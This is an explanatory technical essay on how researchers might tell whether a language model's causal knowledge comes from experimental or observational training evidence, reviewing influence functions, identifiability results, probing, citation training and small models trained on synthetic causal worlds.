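| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly picked out useful documents for one of the four tests, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents mattered slightly more. The comparison also stayed within topics, so it did not directly test whether one bin matters more than another. Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial and are repeating the analysis on two other open models.

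### Putting evidence types in place of topics

A researcher could reuse much of this study, since the documents are public and she could replace the topic classifier with one for evidence type. The new classifier's errors would mix the classes and bring their average scores closer together. She would also have to change several other parts of the design.

The 13 percent of documents that Matlin and colleagues left unsorted came from collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, because the classifiers were built for web pages. Those collections probably hold much of the corpus's experimental evidence. The researcher would also have to replace the standardized averages, which add up to zero across the bins by construction, with the original scores, multiplied by the number of documents in each class and by how often the model saw each document. The training mixture contained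 about 3.87 billion documents before the team removed repeats, so the average document appeared about three times.

Evidence type is also correlated with other features of a document. Trial reports are mostly academic writing about health, so they may score highly on a hormone question because of their subject or style. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions for pretraining, warns of this kind of mistake. Comparing trials with cohort studies within the same topic and format would help, but splitting the 576 topic-and-format bins into four classes (interventional, observational, asserted and neither) gives 2,304 cells, many of them nearly empty. The result would also cover only pretraining. Matlin and colleagues took the test gradients from a version of the model with further training but scored no documents from that stage, so a similar analysis would miss whatever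 a model learned from its own actions.

### How well the scores predict retraining

Researchers usually check influence estimates with the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. *FrED* (2026) describes the calculation. As with datamodels, researchers train models on random subsets of the training data and record how each model does on a question. For each subset, they also add up its documents' influence scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded results.

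A high LDS would still not validate an estimated share. The LDS only compares rankings, so it stays the same if every score is doubled or distorted in any other way that keeps the order. Random subsets also hardly vary in their mix of evidence. If a corpus has 20,000 interventional documents, nearly every random half of it will contain between 9,800 and 10,200 of them, so the test doesn't include models trained with few or none.

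*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the ranking can fail over a full training run. They trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC, a method that traces the effect of each block of text through every update. In a model with 86 million weights, the running gradient grew by at least 0.4 percent per step. Over 30,518 steps that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45 percent of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but the LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, neither of which is distinguishable from chance with 12 subsets per run.

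The same method worked very well over short stretches of training. In four windows of 100 steps on a model of 152 million weights, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. However, the rankings did not carry over to other runs. When the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) changed, the correlation between rankings of the same blocks was at most 0.09. A document's score may therefore describe its influence in one particular run rather than what models generally learn from it.

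Deng and colleagues traced much of the error in trajectory methods to formulas that assume plain gradient descent. Most developers instead use AdamW, an optimizer that carries information from earlier steps and adjusts the step size for each weight. At the highest learning rate they tried, their corrected formula raised the correlation between predicted effects and those measured by retraining from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. For a model with a billion weights, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28, and at a much lower learning rate from 0.33 to 0.67. They measured the effect of leaving an example out of a single update while keeping the rest of the run the same, which should be easier to predict than the effect of removing a document from all of training.

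Gradient-based methods also do worse when many documents state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. When a single document stated a fact, TRAK found it about 90 percent of the time. When 50 documents stated it in different words, TRAK found fewer than 10 percent of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70 to 45 percent. Keyword search did well throughout, though partly because the invented facts had distinctive names.

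They offer two explanations. The evidence in a document often sits in a few tokens, and a score for the whole document buries it under the rest. The usual training loss also gives little credit to tokens the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the other. Famous results such as that of the Women's Health Initiative are the ones a model is likely to predict with confidence, so their documents could score low because the model learned them so well.

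Switching to the log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the success rate from 1 to 100 percent in one setting. In a separate test on real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. For TRAK, changing only the loss increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent. This is good news for the method, but it also means that a defensible choice of loss can completely change which documents get credit. Any share calculated from the scores would probably change too.

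Luo and colleagues present the most direct challenge. They cite two earlier studies in which removing or upweighting examples chosen by influence worked hardly better than doing the same with random examples in large language models. They tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, looking for fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the 2.5 percent of examples rated most influential, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights showed no consistent pattern either.

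Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the model's behaviour strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had therefore found examples the model was sensitive to, but it failed to predict the effect of removing them. The share of a model's knowledge that comes from experiment or from observation depends on that effect.

### The defence from averaging

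Defenders of influence functions can accept that scores for single documents are unreliable and still trust averages over many documents. If the random error in one score is ten times as large as the true value, the error in the average of 10,000 independent scores is a tenth of the true value. Matlin and colleagues aggregate over bins for this reason. Lee and colleagues found some support for this approach in their arithmetic data, which came in four formats. The rankings of single blocks changed with the seed, but the same formats produced the most extreme scores in each run.

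Averaging removes only errors that differ from document to document. If a method undervalues every well-known finding, or favours every document that looks like the test, averaging over a million documents won't reduce the error.

The pattern that Lee and colleagues could reproduce was also in gross influence. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared more than twice as often as their share of the corpus would predict, both among the 5 percent most helpful blocks and among the 5 percent most harmful. Their average scores were close to zero, so a net share would have given these formats almost no credit. Yet when the researchers deleted the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random text. The model may have relied on worked examples partly because the test used the same format.

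Ranking the four formats by how often they appeared among the extreme scores gave the same order as ranking them by how much damage their deletion caused. A random ordering of four items would match 1 time in 24, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Removing a whole class

Adding up scores would misstate the effect of removing a class even if every individual score were exact. In the model with ten reports, the summed scores predict that removing both trials would lower θ by 0.096, but it actually falls by 0.12, from 0.72 to 0.60. They predict that removing the eight cohort studies would raise θ by the same 0.096, but it rises by 0.48, to 1.2. The trials' share of the total influence is therefore 50 percent by the predicted changes but 20 percent by the actual ones.

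The scores go wrong because they treat the curvature as fixed, when removing most of the data also removes most of the curvature. In this simple model, removing a fraction q of the data has 1/(1 − q) times the predicted effect. The error would be negligible for a class that makes up 2 percent of the corpus, which favours the method if interventional evidence is rare. Removing the other 98 percent would have 50 times the predicted effect.

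When documents are redundant, adding up their individual effects can greatly understate their joint effect, even for a rare class. Suppose that each of ten trial reports independently has a 50 percent chance of teaching the model a fact. With all ten, the probability that the model knows the fact is 99.9 percent, and removing any one report lowers it by about 0.1 points. These ten effects add up to about one percentage point, but removing all ten reports lowers the probability by 99.9 points. If the reports were complementary, the sum would overstate the loss.

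Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, state the assumption behind the sums openly. The effect of removing a set A of examples should be close to the total of their separate effects,

δ(A) ≈ Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples in A.

STRIDE estimates each training example's effect without using gradients with respect to the model's weights. It learns small adjustments to the model's internal activity that imitate training on random subsets of the data, and calculates the effects from those adjustments. Dagli and colleagues report a higher LDS than earlier methods on models of up to 1.4 billion weights, but they still assume that the effects of examples add up, and they train the adjustments to fit that assumption. Accounting for overlap between documents would require a term for every pair, as it does for datamodels.

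Two whole classes have only one such term between them, the interaction s, which researchers can measure by retraining. At scales where retraining is practical, they do not need gradient scores to calculate the share, though the scores could still help them find which trial reports are worth rewriting.

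## Inferring the source from a model's answers and internals

Retraining and influence functions require the training data, which many developers keep private. Someone who has only the finished model can still ask it questions and, if the developer has published the weights, examine its internal activity. The best argument for trying this comes from *identifiability*. Data and assumptions identify an effect if they leave only one possible value for it. If observational data do not identify an effect and a model's answer is still correct, the answer must have come from something other than those data.

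### What observational data leave open

Suppose a model has learned only which of the 20,000 women in the invented hormone example took hormones and which fell ill. If everyone had taken hormones, the 208 women who took them and fell ill would still have fallen ill. The records do not show how the other 10,000 women would have fared on hormones, so the total could have been anything from 208 to 10,208. By the same reasoning, between 340 and 10,340 women would have fallen ill if nobody had taken hormones. The relative risk could therefore be anywhere from 0.02 to 30, which includes the true value of 1.3 but also near-total protection.

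The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) say that a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher level. They prove that intervention never collapses to association, and that counterfactuals collapse to intervention only in a set of models with measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being in that set.

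One of their examples has two worlds, each with two hidden fair coins per patient. In the first world, one coin decides whether the patient gets a treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers. In the second, patients get the treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose coins show tails and then heads, but those patients never get it because their coins don't match. In both worlds, an observer sees a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. If a doctor treated everyone, half would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second.

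A model could answer a question about one such treatment correctly by luck, but luck becomes implausible when it answers many questions about the same system correctly. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes systems of n variables in which a description of constant length is enough to answer every observational question, while answering every interventional question takes an amount of information that grows with n². If the interventional answers required 200 bits beyond that description, a guesser would get them all right about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

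### What else a correct answer can rest on

Suppose a model says that estrogen plus progestin does not protect the heart, and its observational data did not identify the effect. The answer could come from interventional evidence, such as the Women's Health Initiative report. It could also come from a textbook sentence, a prior expectation (for instance, that early hopes for a drug often fail) or luck.

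Researchers can partly correct for luck and priors. If a model correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and its guesses are right half the time, about 60 of its correct answers came from knowledge and 20 from guessing. If "no" is the right answer to 70 percent of the questions and the model always guesses "no", only about 33 came from knowledge. But the answers don't show how many of those 60 or 33 came from trial reports and how many from textbook sentences, so the share that came directly from experiments could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Researchers would need the documents to trace the textbook sentences to their own sources.

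The argument's premise is also hard to establish. The nurses' data alone did not identify the effect of hormones, but a corpus also contains other studies and assumptions about which variables matter. Before the trial ended, observational studies that adjusted for socioeconomic status had found no association between hormones and heart disease, so a model could have reached the right conclusion without the trial's results. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem is not a general impossibility result, because suitable assumptions can allow inference from one level to another. To show that a model could not have reached its conclusion this way, a researcher would have to know which studies and assumptions were in its training data, which she does not know.

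Exact figures are better evidence of the source. A model that gives a hazard ratio of 1.24 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.60 almost certainly learned those numbers from the trial's report or from a text that quoted it. This can establish where a single fact came from, but most causal knowledge includes no detail that identifies its source.

A model's mistakes can help rule out a source. Plečko and colleagues point out that causal assumptions also can't determine an effect without the correct observational distribution. If a model correctly states the effect of hormones on heart disease but gives badly wrong rates of the disease for women who do and do not take them, it probably did not calculate the effect from those rates. It could still have learned the effect from a trial report or a textbook.

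### The kernel obstruction theorem

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that the usual ways of training or prompting a language model cannot teach it to distinguish causal graphs that produce nearly the same observational data. If they are right, a model that does distinguish such graphs must have relied on something beyond those methods.

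Their theorem concerns *kernel predictors*, which score an input z by

s(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩,

where φ(z) is a fixed list of features and w is a list of learned weights whose overall length is at most B. A large neural network behaves roughly like this in the *lazy regime*, where training changes its features very little. Suppose that no feature list is longer than κ and that two inputs have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, where 1 means that their features point in the same direction. The theorem states that

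|s(z₁) − s(z₂)| ≤ Bκ√(2δ).

With B and κ equal to 1, the largest possible difference is 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo apply this bound to written problems that list the correlations among d variables. The text grows with d², but the part that separates the right answer from a wrong one stays about the same length. The two inputs therefore become more alike as d grows, and the difference in their scores shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

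The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that networks must leave the lazy regime to learn new features, and they leave open whether doing so would remove the obstruction. The last step of their proof also requires the two feature lists to have the same length. If both point in the same direction but one has length 1 and the other 0.5, δ is zero and the formula allows no difference between the scores, yet they can differ by half of B. Their main example also doesn't fit the paper's definition of near-misses as graphs whose independences differ. It compares a chain (A causes B, which causes C) with a fork (B causes both A and C), which imply exactly the same independences, so no method could use those independences to tell them apart.

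The theorem also has little bearing on text that reports interventions, because it depends on how similar two texts are and not on whether anyone intervened. "Hormones raise the risk" and "Hormones lower the risk" are short and differ in a large fraction of their words, so the limit on them is loose. The limit would be tighter for two long reports that differ only in whether the women were assigned their tablets at random or chose them. If a model did train in the lazy regime, it might have trouble telling a trial from a cohort study, but it could still learn the result either one reported.

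### What causal benchmarks measure

Roy and Parbhoo tested their ideas on Corr2Cause, a benchmark that Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each question lists the correlations and independences among a few variables with names like A and B, and asks whether a causal claim follows. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses valid claims or accepts invalid ones.

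| Model | Asked directly | With A-CBO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 29.1 | not tested |
| LLaMA-7B | 26.8 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.1 | 87.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.2 | 93.2 |

In A-CBO, Roy and Parbhoo's method, a language model proposes several causal graphs, and an outside program then asks it simple questions, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The program raises the probability of the graphs that predicted the model's reply. With an assumed error rate of 10 percent, each reply multiplies the odds of a graph that predicted it by nine, relative to one that did not.

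Roy and Parbhoo call the language model an "interventional oracle" and argue that reliable replies carry the same logical content as a physical experiment. The replies may well be correct, but they are not interventional evidence, because nobody sets the value of any variable. The variables are letters with no counterpart in the world, so the model can only infer its replies from the correlations in the question.

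Jin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 200,000 Corr2Cause examples and reached an F1 of 92.0. GLM-5.1 reached almost the same score with A-CBO and no such training, so a high score does not show how a model became able to answer. It also does not show whether the model's knowledge came from experiment or observation, because the questions supply the facts, as they do in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The questions in CLadder, a related benchmark that covers all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, also include the relevant causal links and probabilities.

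Even competence can be hard to judge from these scores. Fine-tuned models do much worse on Corr2Cause when researchers just rename the variables, which suggests that the models learned partly from the wording. Roy and Parbhoo also built a version with up to 24 variables, in which the right answer to every test question was "no". GLM-5.1 with A-CBO averaged 86.0 percent on it and a small fine-tuned model 52.2 percent, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. The low scores in the table's first column may not apply to newer models. Roy and Parbhoo cite strong results for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025, when the prompt spelled out the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs.

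### Traces of the training data in a model's answers

If a model did better on causal statements from its training data than on new ones, its answers would at least indicate which statements it had seen. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested for this difference using conclusions from medical abstracts. Half came from The Pile, a public collection used to train six of the seven models, and half from abstracts published after the models' training. The models classified each sentence as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship.

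The six models were right 17.5 to 25.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent, and their accuracy on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 points. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack a structured representation of causes and that too little exposure is not the problem. The test supports this only weakly, because a model that is guessing cannot benefit from having seen a sentence before. For several models, the spread of probability over the possible answers did differ significantly between seen and unseen sentences. Exposure may therefore affect a model's probabilities without noticeably changing its accuracy, although the difference could also come from a change in style between old and new abstracts.

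A harder problem is that a model may combine what it learned from different kinds of text. Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *Unveiling Causal Calibration*, distinguish explicit statements, such as "the probability of developing lung cancer is 20%" for long-term smokers, from implicit presentations, such as a survey table from which a reader could calculate the figure. They fine-tuned models on implicit presentations and tested whether this changed the models' answers to explicit questions. They also gave models prompts that contained both forms. The results suggest that larger models store the two kinds of information in a partly shared way, while smaller models seem less able to combine them.

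If so, it would be harder to infer the source of an answer as models grow, since a table and a sentence could change a large model's answer in the same way. However, whether evidence is explicit or implicit doesn't determine whether it is experimental or observational, since a table can come from a trial and a sentence can report a cohort study.

Comparing models from different years is another option. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight models with the same design, each trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024. For each of 16,239 exam questions, they measured how much the models disagreed about the probability of the question and its correct answer:

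variability = standard deviation of the log-loss across the eight models / its mean.

The measure shows how sensitive a piece of knowledge is to the mix of training data, without a search of the corpus. For example, if a drug's first large trial appeared in 2020, and models from 2021 onwards gave the trial's conclusion a much higher probability than earlier models did, the trial was probably the reason. But news reports and revised guidelines would have appeared in the same years, so the jump would combine the effects of the trial report and everything people wrote about it. Su and colleagues also caution that the year is when someone collected a page, not when its facts originated.

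### Probing for evidence type

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. To test whether a model represents the evidence behind a claim, a researcher could write several hundred claims, half from trials and half from cohort studies. She would run the model on each claim, record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers h, and fit

P(trial | h) = σ(w · h + b),

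where σ converts any number into a probability. If the probe then did well on new claims, the layer would contain information that goes along with evidence type. That information might only be the topic, since trials often test drugs and cohort studies often cover diets, so she would have to match the claims by subject.

A model's final weights may not show how it learned a fact, because they are the starting weights plus the sum of all updates, and different updates can have the same sum. In the earlier model with one weight, eight cohort studies and two trials gave an average of 0.72. Six cohort studies reporting 0.6 and four trials reporting 0.9 would give the same average. Someone who had only the weight could not tell whether trials made up 20 or 40 percent of the data.

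A large model has room to store a label for every document in its training data. Seven billion 16-bit weights hold 112 billion bits, and a one-bit label for each of the 1.26 billion documents in OLMo 3's corpus would take up about 1 percent of that. But pretraining rewards a model for storing such a label only where it helps predict text. The label often helps with text about famous studies, because later writers discuss how the researchers got their results.

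A model can learn that a study was an experiment separately from learning what the study found. It might learn from a newspaper that the Women's Health Initiative was a randomized trial, and from a textbook, which mentions no trial, that hormones do not protect the heart. A probe could then find a clear representation of "this was an experiment" associated with the claim, even though the model never read the trial's results. Conversely, a model could learn the trial's hazard ratio from a table with no heading and have no such representation. Activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another, can show whether the model uses the representation when it answers, but not which documents produced it.

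To separate the two, a researcher could invent several hundred drugs and add text to the training data describing each as tested in a randomized trial. For a random half, the results would appear only in trial reports, and for the rest only in surveys. If a probe could tell the halves apart on drugs it was not trained on, it would be detecting where the results came from, because the general description would be the same for every drug. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though it would be affordable with a small model.

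### Tracing a component to its training data

Researchers can also start from a part of the model whose function they understand. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt influence functions to estimate which training examples shaped a particular component. They replace the model's answer with a measure f of how well the component does its job, and use only the component's own weights, θ_c:

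influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H_c⁻¹ ∇f, with all derivatives taken with respect to θ_c.

They mainly studied *induction heads*, components that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. In models with 14 to 160 million weights, removing the most influential examples (at most 10 percent of the total) delayed or weakened the formation of these heads, and repeating those examples sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code.

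The altered models eventually reached similar scores for the heads, so the selected examples mostly determined how fast the heads formed, not whether they did. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues examined which examples ranked highest but did not retrain the models.

This method requires the training data, so it does not help with a closed model. It also traces an ability rather than a fact. A model may read a trial report about hormones using induction heads that XML code helped to form, but the XML code is not evidence about hormones. Even if researchers found a component that handles confounding, tracing it to statistics textbooks would not reveal which studies taught the model about a particular drug.

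### Training a model to cite its sources

Developers could instead train a model to link what it learns to its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a model to associate each document's contents with a unique identifier, then to give that identifier when it answered a question. On synthetic data, the model could cite its sources faithfully without becoming much worse at predicting text, but it needed varied versions of the training documents.

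*Cite Pretrain* (2025) applies a similar approach to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. It further pretrains the models on text that links facts to their sources, then trains them to answer and cite. One version adds 1.47 billion tokens of rewritten text to train the model to go from a fact to the documents that support it.

A developer could include the evidence type in each document's identifier, so that the model cited "trial" or "cohort study" along with the document. This would only work for knowledge that the model learned from documents with identifiers, and labelling the documents would involve the same errors as before. A correct citation would also name a document that supports the answer, which may not be the one the model learned it from. When several documents contain the same information, the model might give the same answer without any particular one of them.

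## Small models trained on known mixtures of evidence

A researcher can avoid many of these obstacles by training her model on text about an invented world. She writes the structural causal model herself, so she knows the true effect of each variable on every other. A program then generates the text, either by simulating the world without intervention or by setting a variable and recording what follows, so she can correctly label every record as observation or experiment. If the model is small, retraining it on a different mixture of the two is practical. However, such worlds have only a handful of variables, and the text lacks the textbooks, rumours and half-remembered findings found in a real corpus.

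### Learning a method from records of experiments

The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained on records of an expert's experiments could use a causal link that was absent from its training data. Its choices agreed with the best possible strategy significantly more often than with any of four crude rules that might have explained this success, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value or acting on the variable that correlated most strongly with the agent's target.

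The agent had to run experiments at test time to score well. A version that only watched the variables change by themselves, in both training and the test, scored much lower, though higher than one that neither watched nor intervened.

The variety of the training worlds also mattered. The records covered 1,277 causal structures. When the researchers cut these to 428 by ruling out more kinds of link, the agent generalized less well to new ones, and with 195 it generalized poorly. The program could generate unlimited episodes from any structure by varying the strength of the links, so the agent did worse because it saw fewer structures, not because it had too little interventional data.

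A further experiment shows that explanations can resolve an ambiguity in the training data. Agents saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and earned a reward for picking the right one. In the training records, the rewarded object was always unique in all three respects, so no amount of such data could reveal which attribute mattered. The researchers also trained the agents to predict a sentence explaining each reward. In a later test, different objects were unique in different respects. Agents whose explanations had mentioned shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape, and likewise for texture.

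In the terms used earlier, these explanations are asserted causal claims, and they supplied information that the confounded data lacked. The agent learned this information from neither observation nor experiment, so dividing its knowledge between those two sources would leave it out.

Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it a prompt with four examples of experiments on such objects, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could work out by experiment that the third feature determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

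### Storing facts about particular worlds

An agent that finds the causal links afresh in each episode does not need to remember any of them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, studied a model that had to store facts about particular worlds in its weights, as a language model does with facts about hormones. Each of their worlds has four variables that follow

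Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ Vᵢ,

where Uⱼ is random noise and the sum runs over the variables that come before Vⱼ. Each w is −1, 0 or 1. With four constants and six possible links, this gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 worlds, and each one had its own four-letter name.

The training text contained two kinds of string. A data string gave a world's name, up to two interventions and the resulting values, including noise. An inference string gave a world's name, some observed values and up to two interventions, followed by the correct answer to a counterfactual question about what values the variables would have taken.

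Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 of the worlds, they trained it only on data strings. Its answers to counterfactual questions about those worlds were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a program that always gives the average answer. It did equally well on worlds for which it was trained on both kinds of string.

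Only the data strings gave the model any information about the 1,000 worlds beyond their arbitrary names. The model saw counterfactual questions only in the inference strings, which contain correct answers but no data and so are more like a textbook than a report of a trial.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal links inside the model. Linear probes on the seventh layer identified a world's weights correctly in 45 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the weight, compared with 33 percent for guessing. In one example, they altered the model's internal activity until a probe detected a link from V₁ to V₂ that the world did not have. The model's answers changed to those that would be correct if the link existed.

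This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a usable causal model of a world, but it does not show that the interventions were necessary. Variables can affect only later ones, their order is the same in every world, and there are no hidden confounders. Someone who knew this could estimate every weight from observational records alone, by regressing each variable on the ones before it. Training a second model on data strings without interventions would have tested whether the transformer could do the same.

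*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) describes less successful learning. The researchers turned invented worlds of true-or-false variables into text, fine-tuned existing language models on it and varied the mix of training data. They tested the models on simple prediction, on association and on intervention. The models learned individual causal mechanisms and could handle a changed distribution if the training data included some examples from it. They struggled to combine mechanisms into new causal chains, handle new kinds of scenario and carry knowledge from one task to another.

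The two results may differ because the tests resembled the training data to different degrees. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested their model on 1,000 worlds of the same form as 58,049 others for which it had seen worked answers. Lampinen and colleagues' agent also generalized well only when its training had covered many structures.

### Worlds in which observation misleads

Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, made the most direct test of whether the proportion of interventional data matters. It varies that proportion from zero to 100 percent, in worlds where observation gives the wrong answer. These worlds are built around Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship between two variables reverses once a third is taken into account, as it does in the invented table on hormones. In each test world, a hidden variable Z affects both X and Y:

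X = ρA · tanh(Z) + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

Y = −ρB · tanh(Z) + C · tanh(X) + 0.3 · noise

Tanh keeps large values within bounds, and ρ, which was 0.9 in the tests, sets the strength of the confounding. A high Z raises X and lowers Y, so high values of X tend to occur with low values of Y, even though X itself raises Y. Xun defines the effect of X on Y as half the difference in average Y between setting X to 1 and setting it to −1. In one sampled world, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, while the estimated effect was +0.53. All 50 test worlds had a negative correlation and a positive effect.

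The model was a transformer with 25.7 million parameters. Each training example contained a few records from one world, with values for its 5 to 12 variables, followed by a question such as what Y would be under do(X = 0.5). Xun trained the model for 20,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 1.28 million examples, and generated new worlds throughout.

The test worlds were also new, so the weights could not contain facts about them. When Xun trained a model without records in the prompt, its predictions for Y hardly changed with X. The study therefore measures how a model uses evidence in the prompt. This is like asking a language model to interpret the abstract of a hormone trial rather than to recall what it knows about hormones.

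### Raising the interventional fraction

Xun trained six models on sets of examples that were 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 percent interventional. The records in the prompt were always observational. To measure each model's response, Xun asked for Y at five values of X and fitted a straight line through the answers.

As the interventional fraction rose from 0 to 100 percent, the average size of the slope rose from 0.169 to 0.384, but its sign stayed negative when it should have been positive. From the lowest of the six fractions to the highest, the models got the sign right in 50, 30, 20, 40, 40 and 40 percent of worlds. Xun concludes that a model learns how strongly to respond from interventional data but copies the direction from the observational records in the prompt, and that this refutes the hypothesis that more interventional data help a model get the causal direction right.

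However, the prompts may not have contained enough information for a model to get the direction right. Records of X and Y without Z, like the bottom row of the invented hormone table, can fit both a world in which X raises Y and one in which X lowers it. No amount of training could teach a model to tell the two apart from those records alone. Records of other variables, or knowledge of the exact equations that generate the worlds, might narrow the possibilities, but a prompt with four records contains little information.

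When the records don't determine the answer, a model can only give the answer that was usually right after similar prompts in training. Xun notes that in a world of n variables, only about one in n possible questions is about the confounded pair, which is 8 to 20 percent here. For most other pairs, the correlation has the same sign as the effect. The models therefore learned a rule that worked for most of their training questions, but were tested only on exceptions. A reader who had found cohort studies reliable for most drugs would make the same mistake about hormones and heart disease.

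The evidence from the six models is also limited. Their accuracies come in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests ten test worlds per model, and Xun reports no repeat runs with other random seeds for this comparison. Four correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from 12 to 74 percent, so the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement from training on 100 percent rather than 0 percent interventional data.

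### Changing the evidence in the prompt

In a larger comparison using 50 worlds, Xun varied the records instead. Xun trained three models entirely on interventional examples, each with a different kind of record in its prompts, and tested each model on the kind of prompt it was trained on. An answer counted as flat if the slope was between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Flat | Wrong sign | Average slope as a fraction of the true slope |
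|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Both | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Interventional | 41 | 5 | 4 | +0.42 |

Some wrong signs are unavoidable because each interventional record is a single noisy result. Xun simulated an ideal reader that fits a straight line through four interventional records, and it got the sign wrong in 26 percent of worlds. Averaging each answer over eight independent sets of records reduced this to 9 percent. The results in the table use the same averaging, so noise alone should produce four or five wrong signs in 50 worlds. The model with interventional prompts had four, and the other counts, 19 and 29, are far too high for noise to explain. Mixed prompts contained only two interventional records, so their error rate from noise is probably above 9 percent, but it would have to be about four times that to explain 19 wrong signs.

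These results are also more reproducible than those on the interventional fraction. The model with mixed prompts got 18 worlds right with each of three random seeds, and the model with interventional prompts got 41 and 44 right with two seeds. A 0.93-billion-parameter version also made more sign errors with mixed prompts than with interventional ones.

The three models differ in both their training and their test prompts, so we cannot tell from the table which caused the errors. To separate the two, Xun tested the model trained on mixed prompts with the observational records erased. This model then got the sign right in seven of nine worlds, and its average slope was 0.56 times the true one. The model trained on interventional prompts reached 0.55 on the same worlds. The model trained on mixed prompts had therefore learned to use interventional records, but did not do so when observational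 records were present.

Nine worlds is a small sample, but another test supports the result. Xun gave the same model four interventional records along with one, two or four observational ones. Among the 37 worlds where the model gave a readable answer every time, it got the sign right in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. Its average slope fell from 0.47 to 0.04 of the true slope, even though the interventional evidence stayed the same.

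The content of the observational records also mattered. Across 33 worlds, the model got 16 signs right with four true observational records, 21 with records from a different world, 20 with records whose correlations had been scrambled, and 25 with every value replaced by zero. The format of the records alone therefore did not cause the full effect, although even irrelevant numbers seem to have caused some of it.

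Xun reports that, in one control, doubling the interventional records in mixed prompts from two to four gave identical results over 50 worlds, with averages matching to three decimal places. This would be surprising if the prompts differed, so the change may not have taken effect in one of the runs.

### Why a model might prefer the observational records

Relying on the observational records may have been a sensible strategy during training. As an illustration, the correlation might have the right sign for seven out of eight questions, while the interventional records would suggest the right sign 74 percent of the time, as the 26 percent noise floor implies. If their errors are independent, the correlation would be right in about 71 percent of the cases where the two disagree. This example shows why Xun calls the shortcut "distributionally rational". A model trained mostly on confounded pairs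 might learn to rely on the interventional records instead, and training one would be a useful test of this explanation.

*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) describes a related problem in small transformers that learned about a single invented world. Each variable in that world gets a value μ from its causes, but with some probability, such as 10 percent, the value's sign flips before it affects other variables. The variable's effects therefore contain information about whether the sign flipped.

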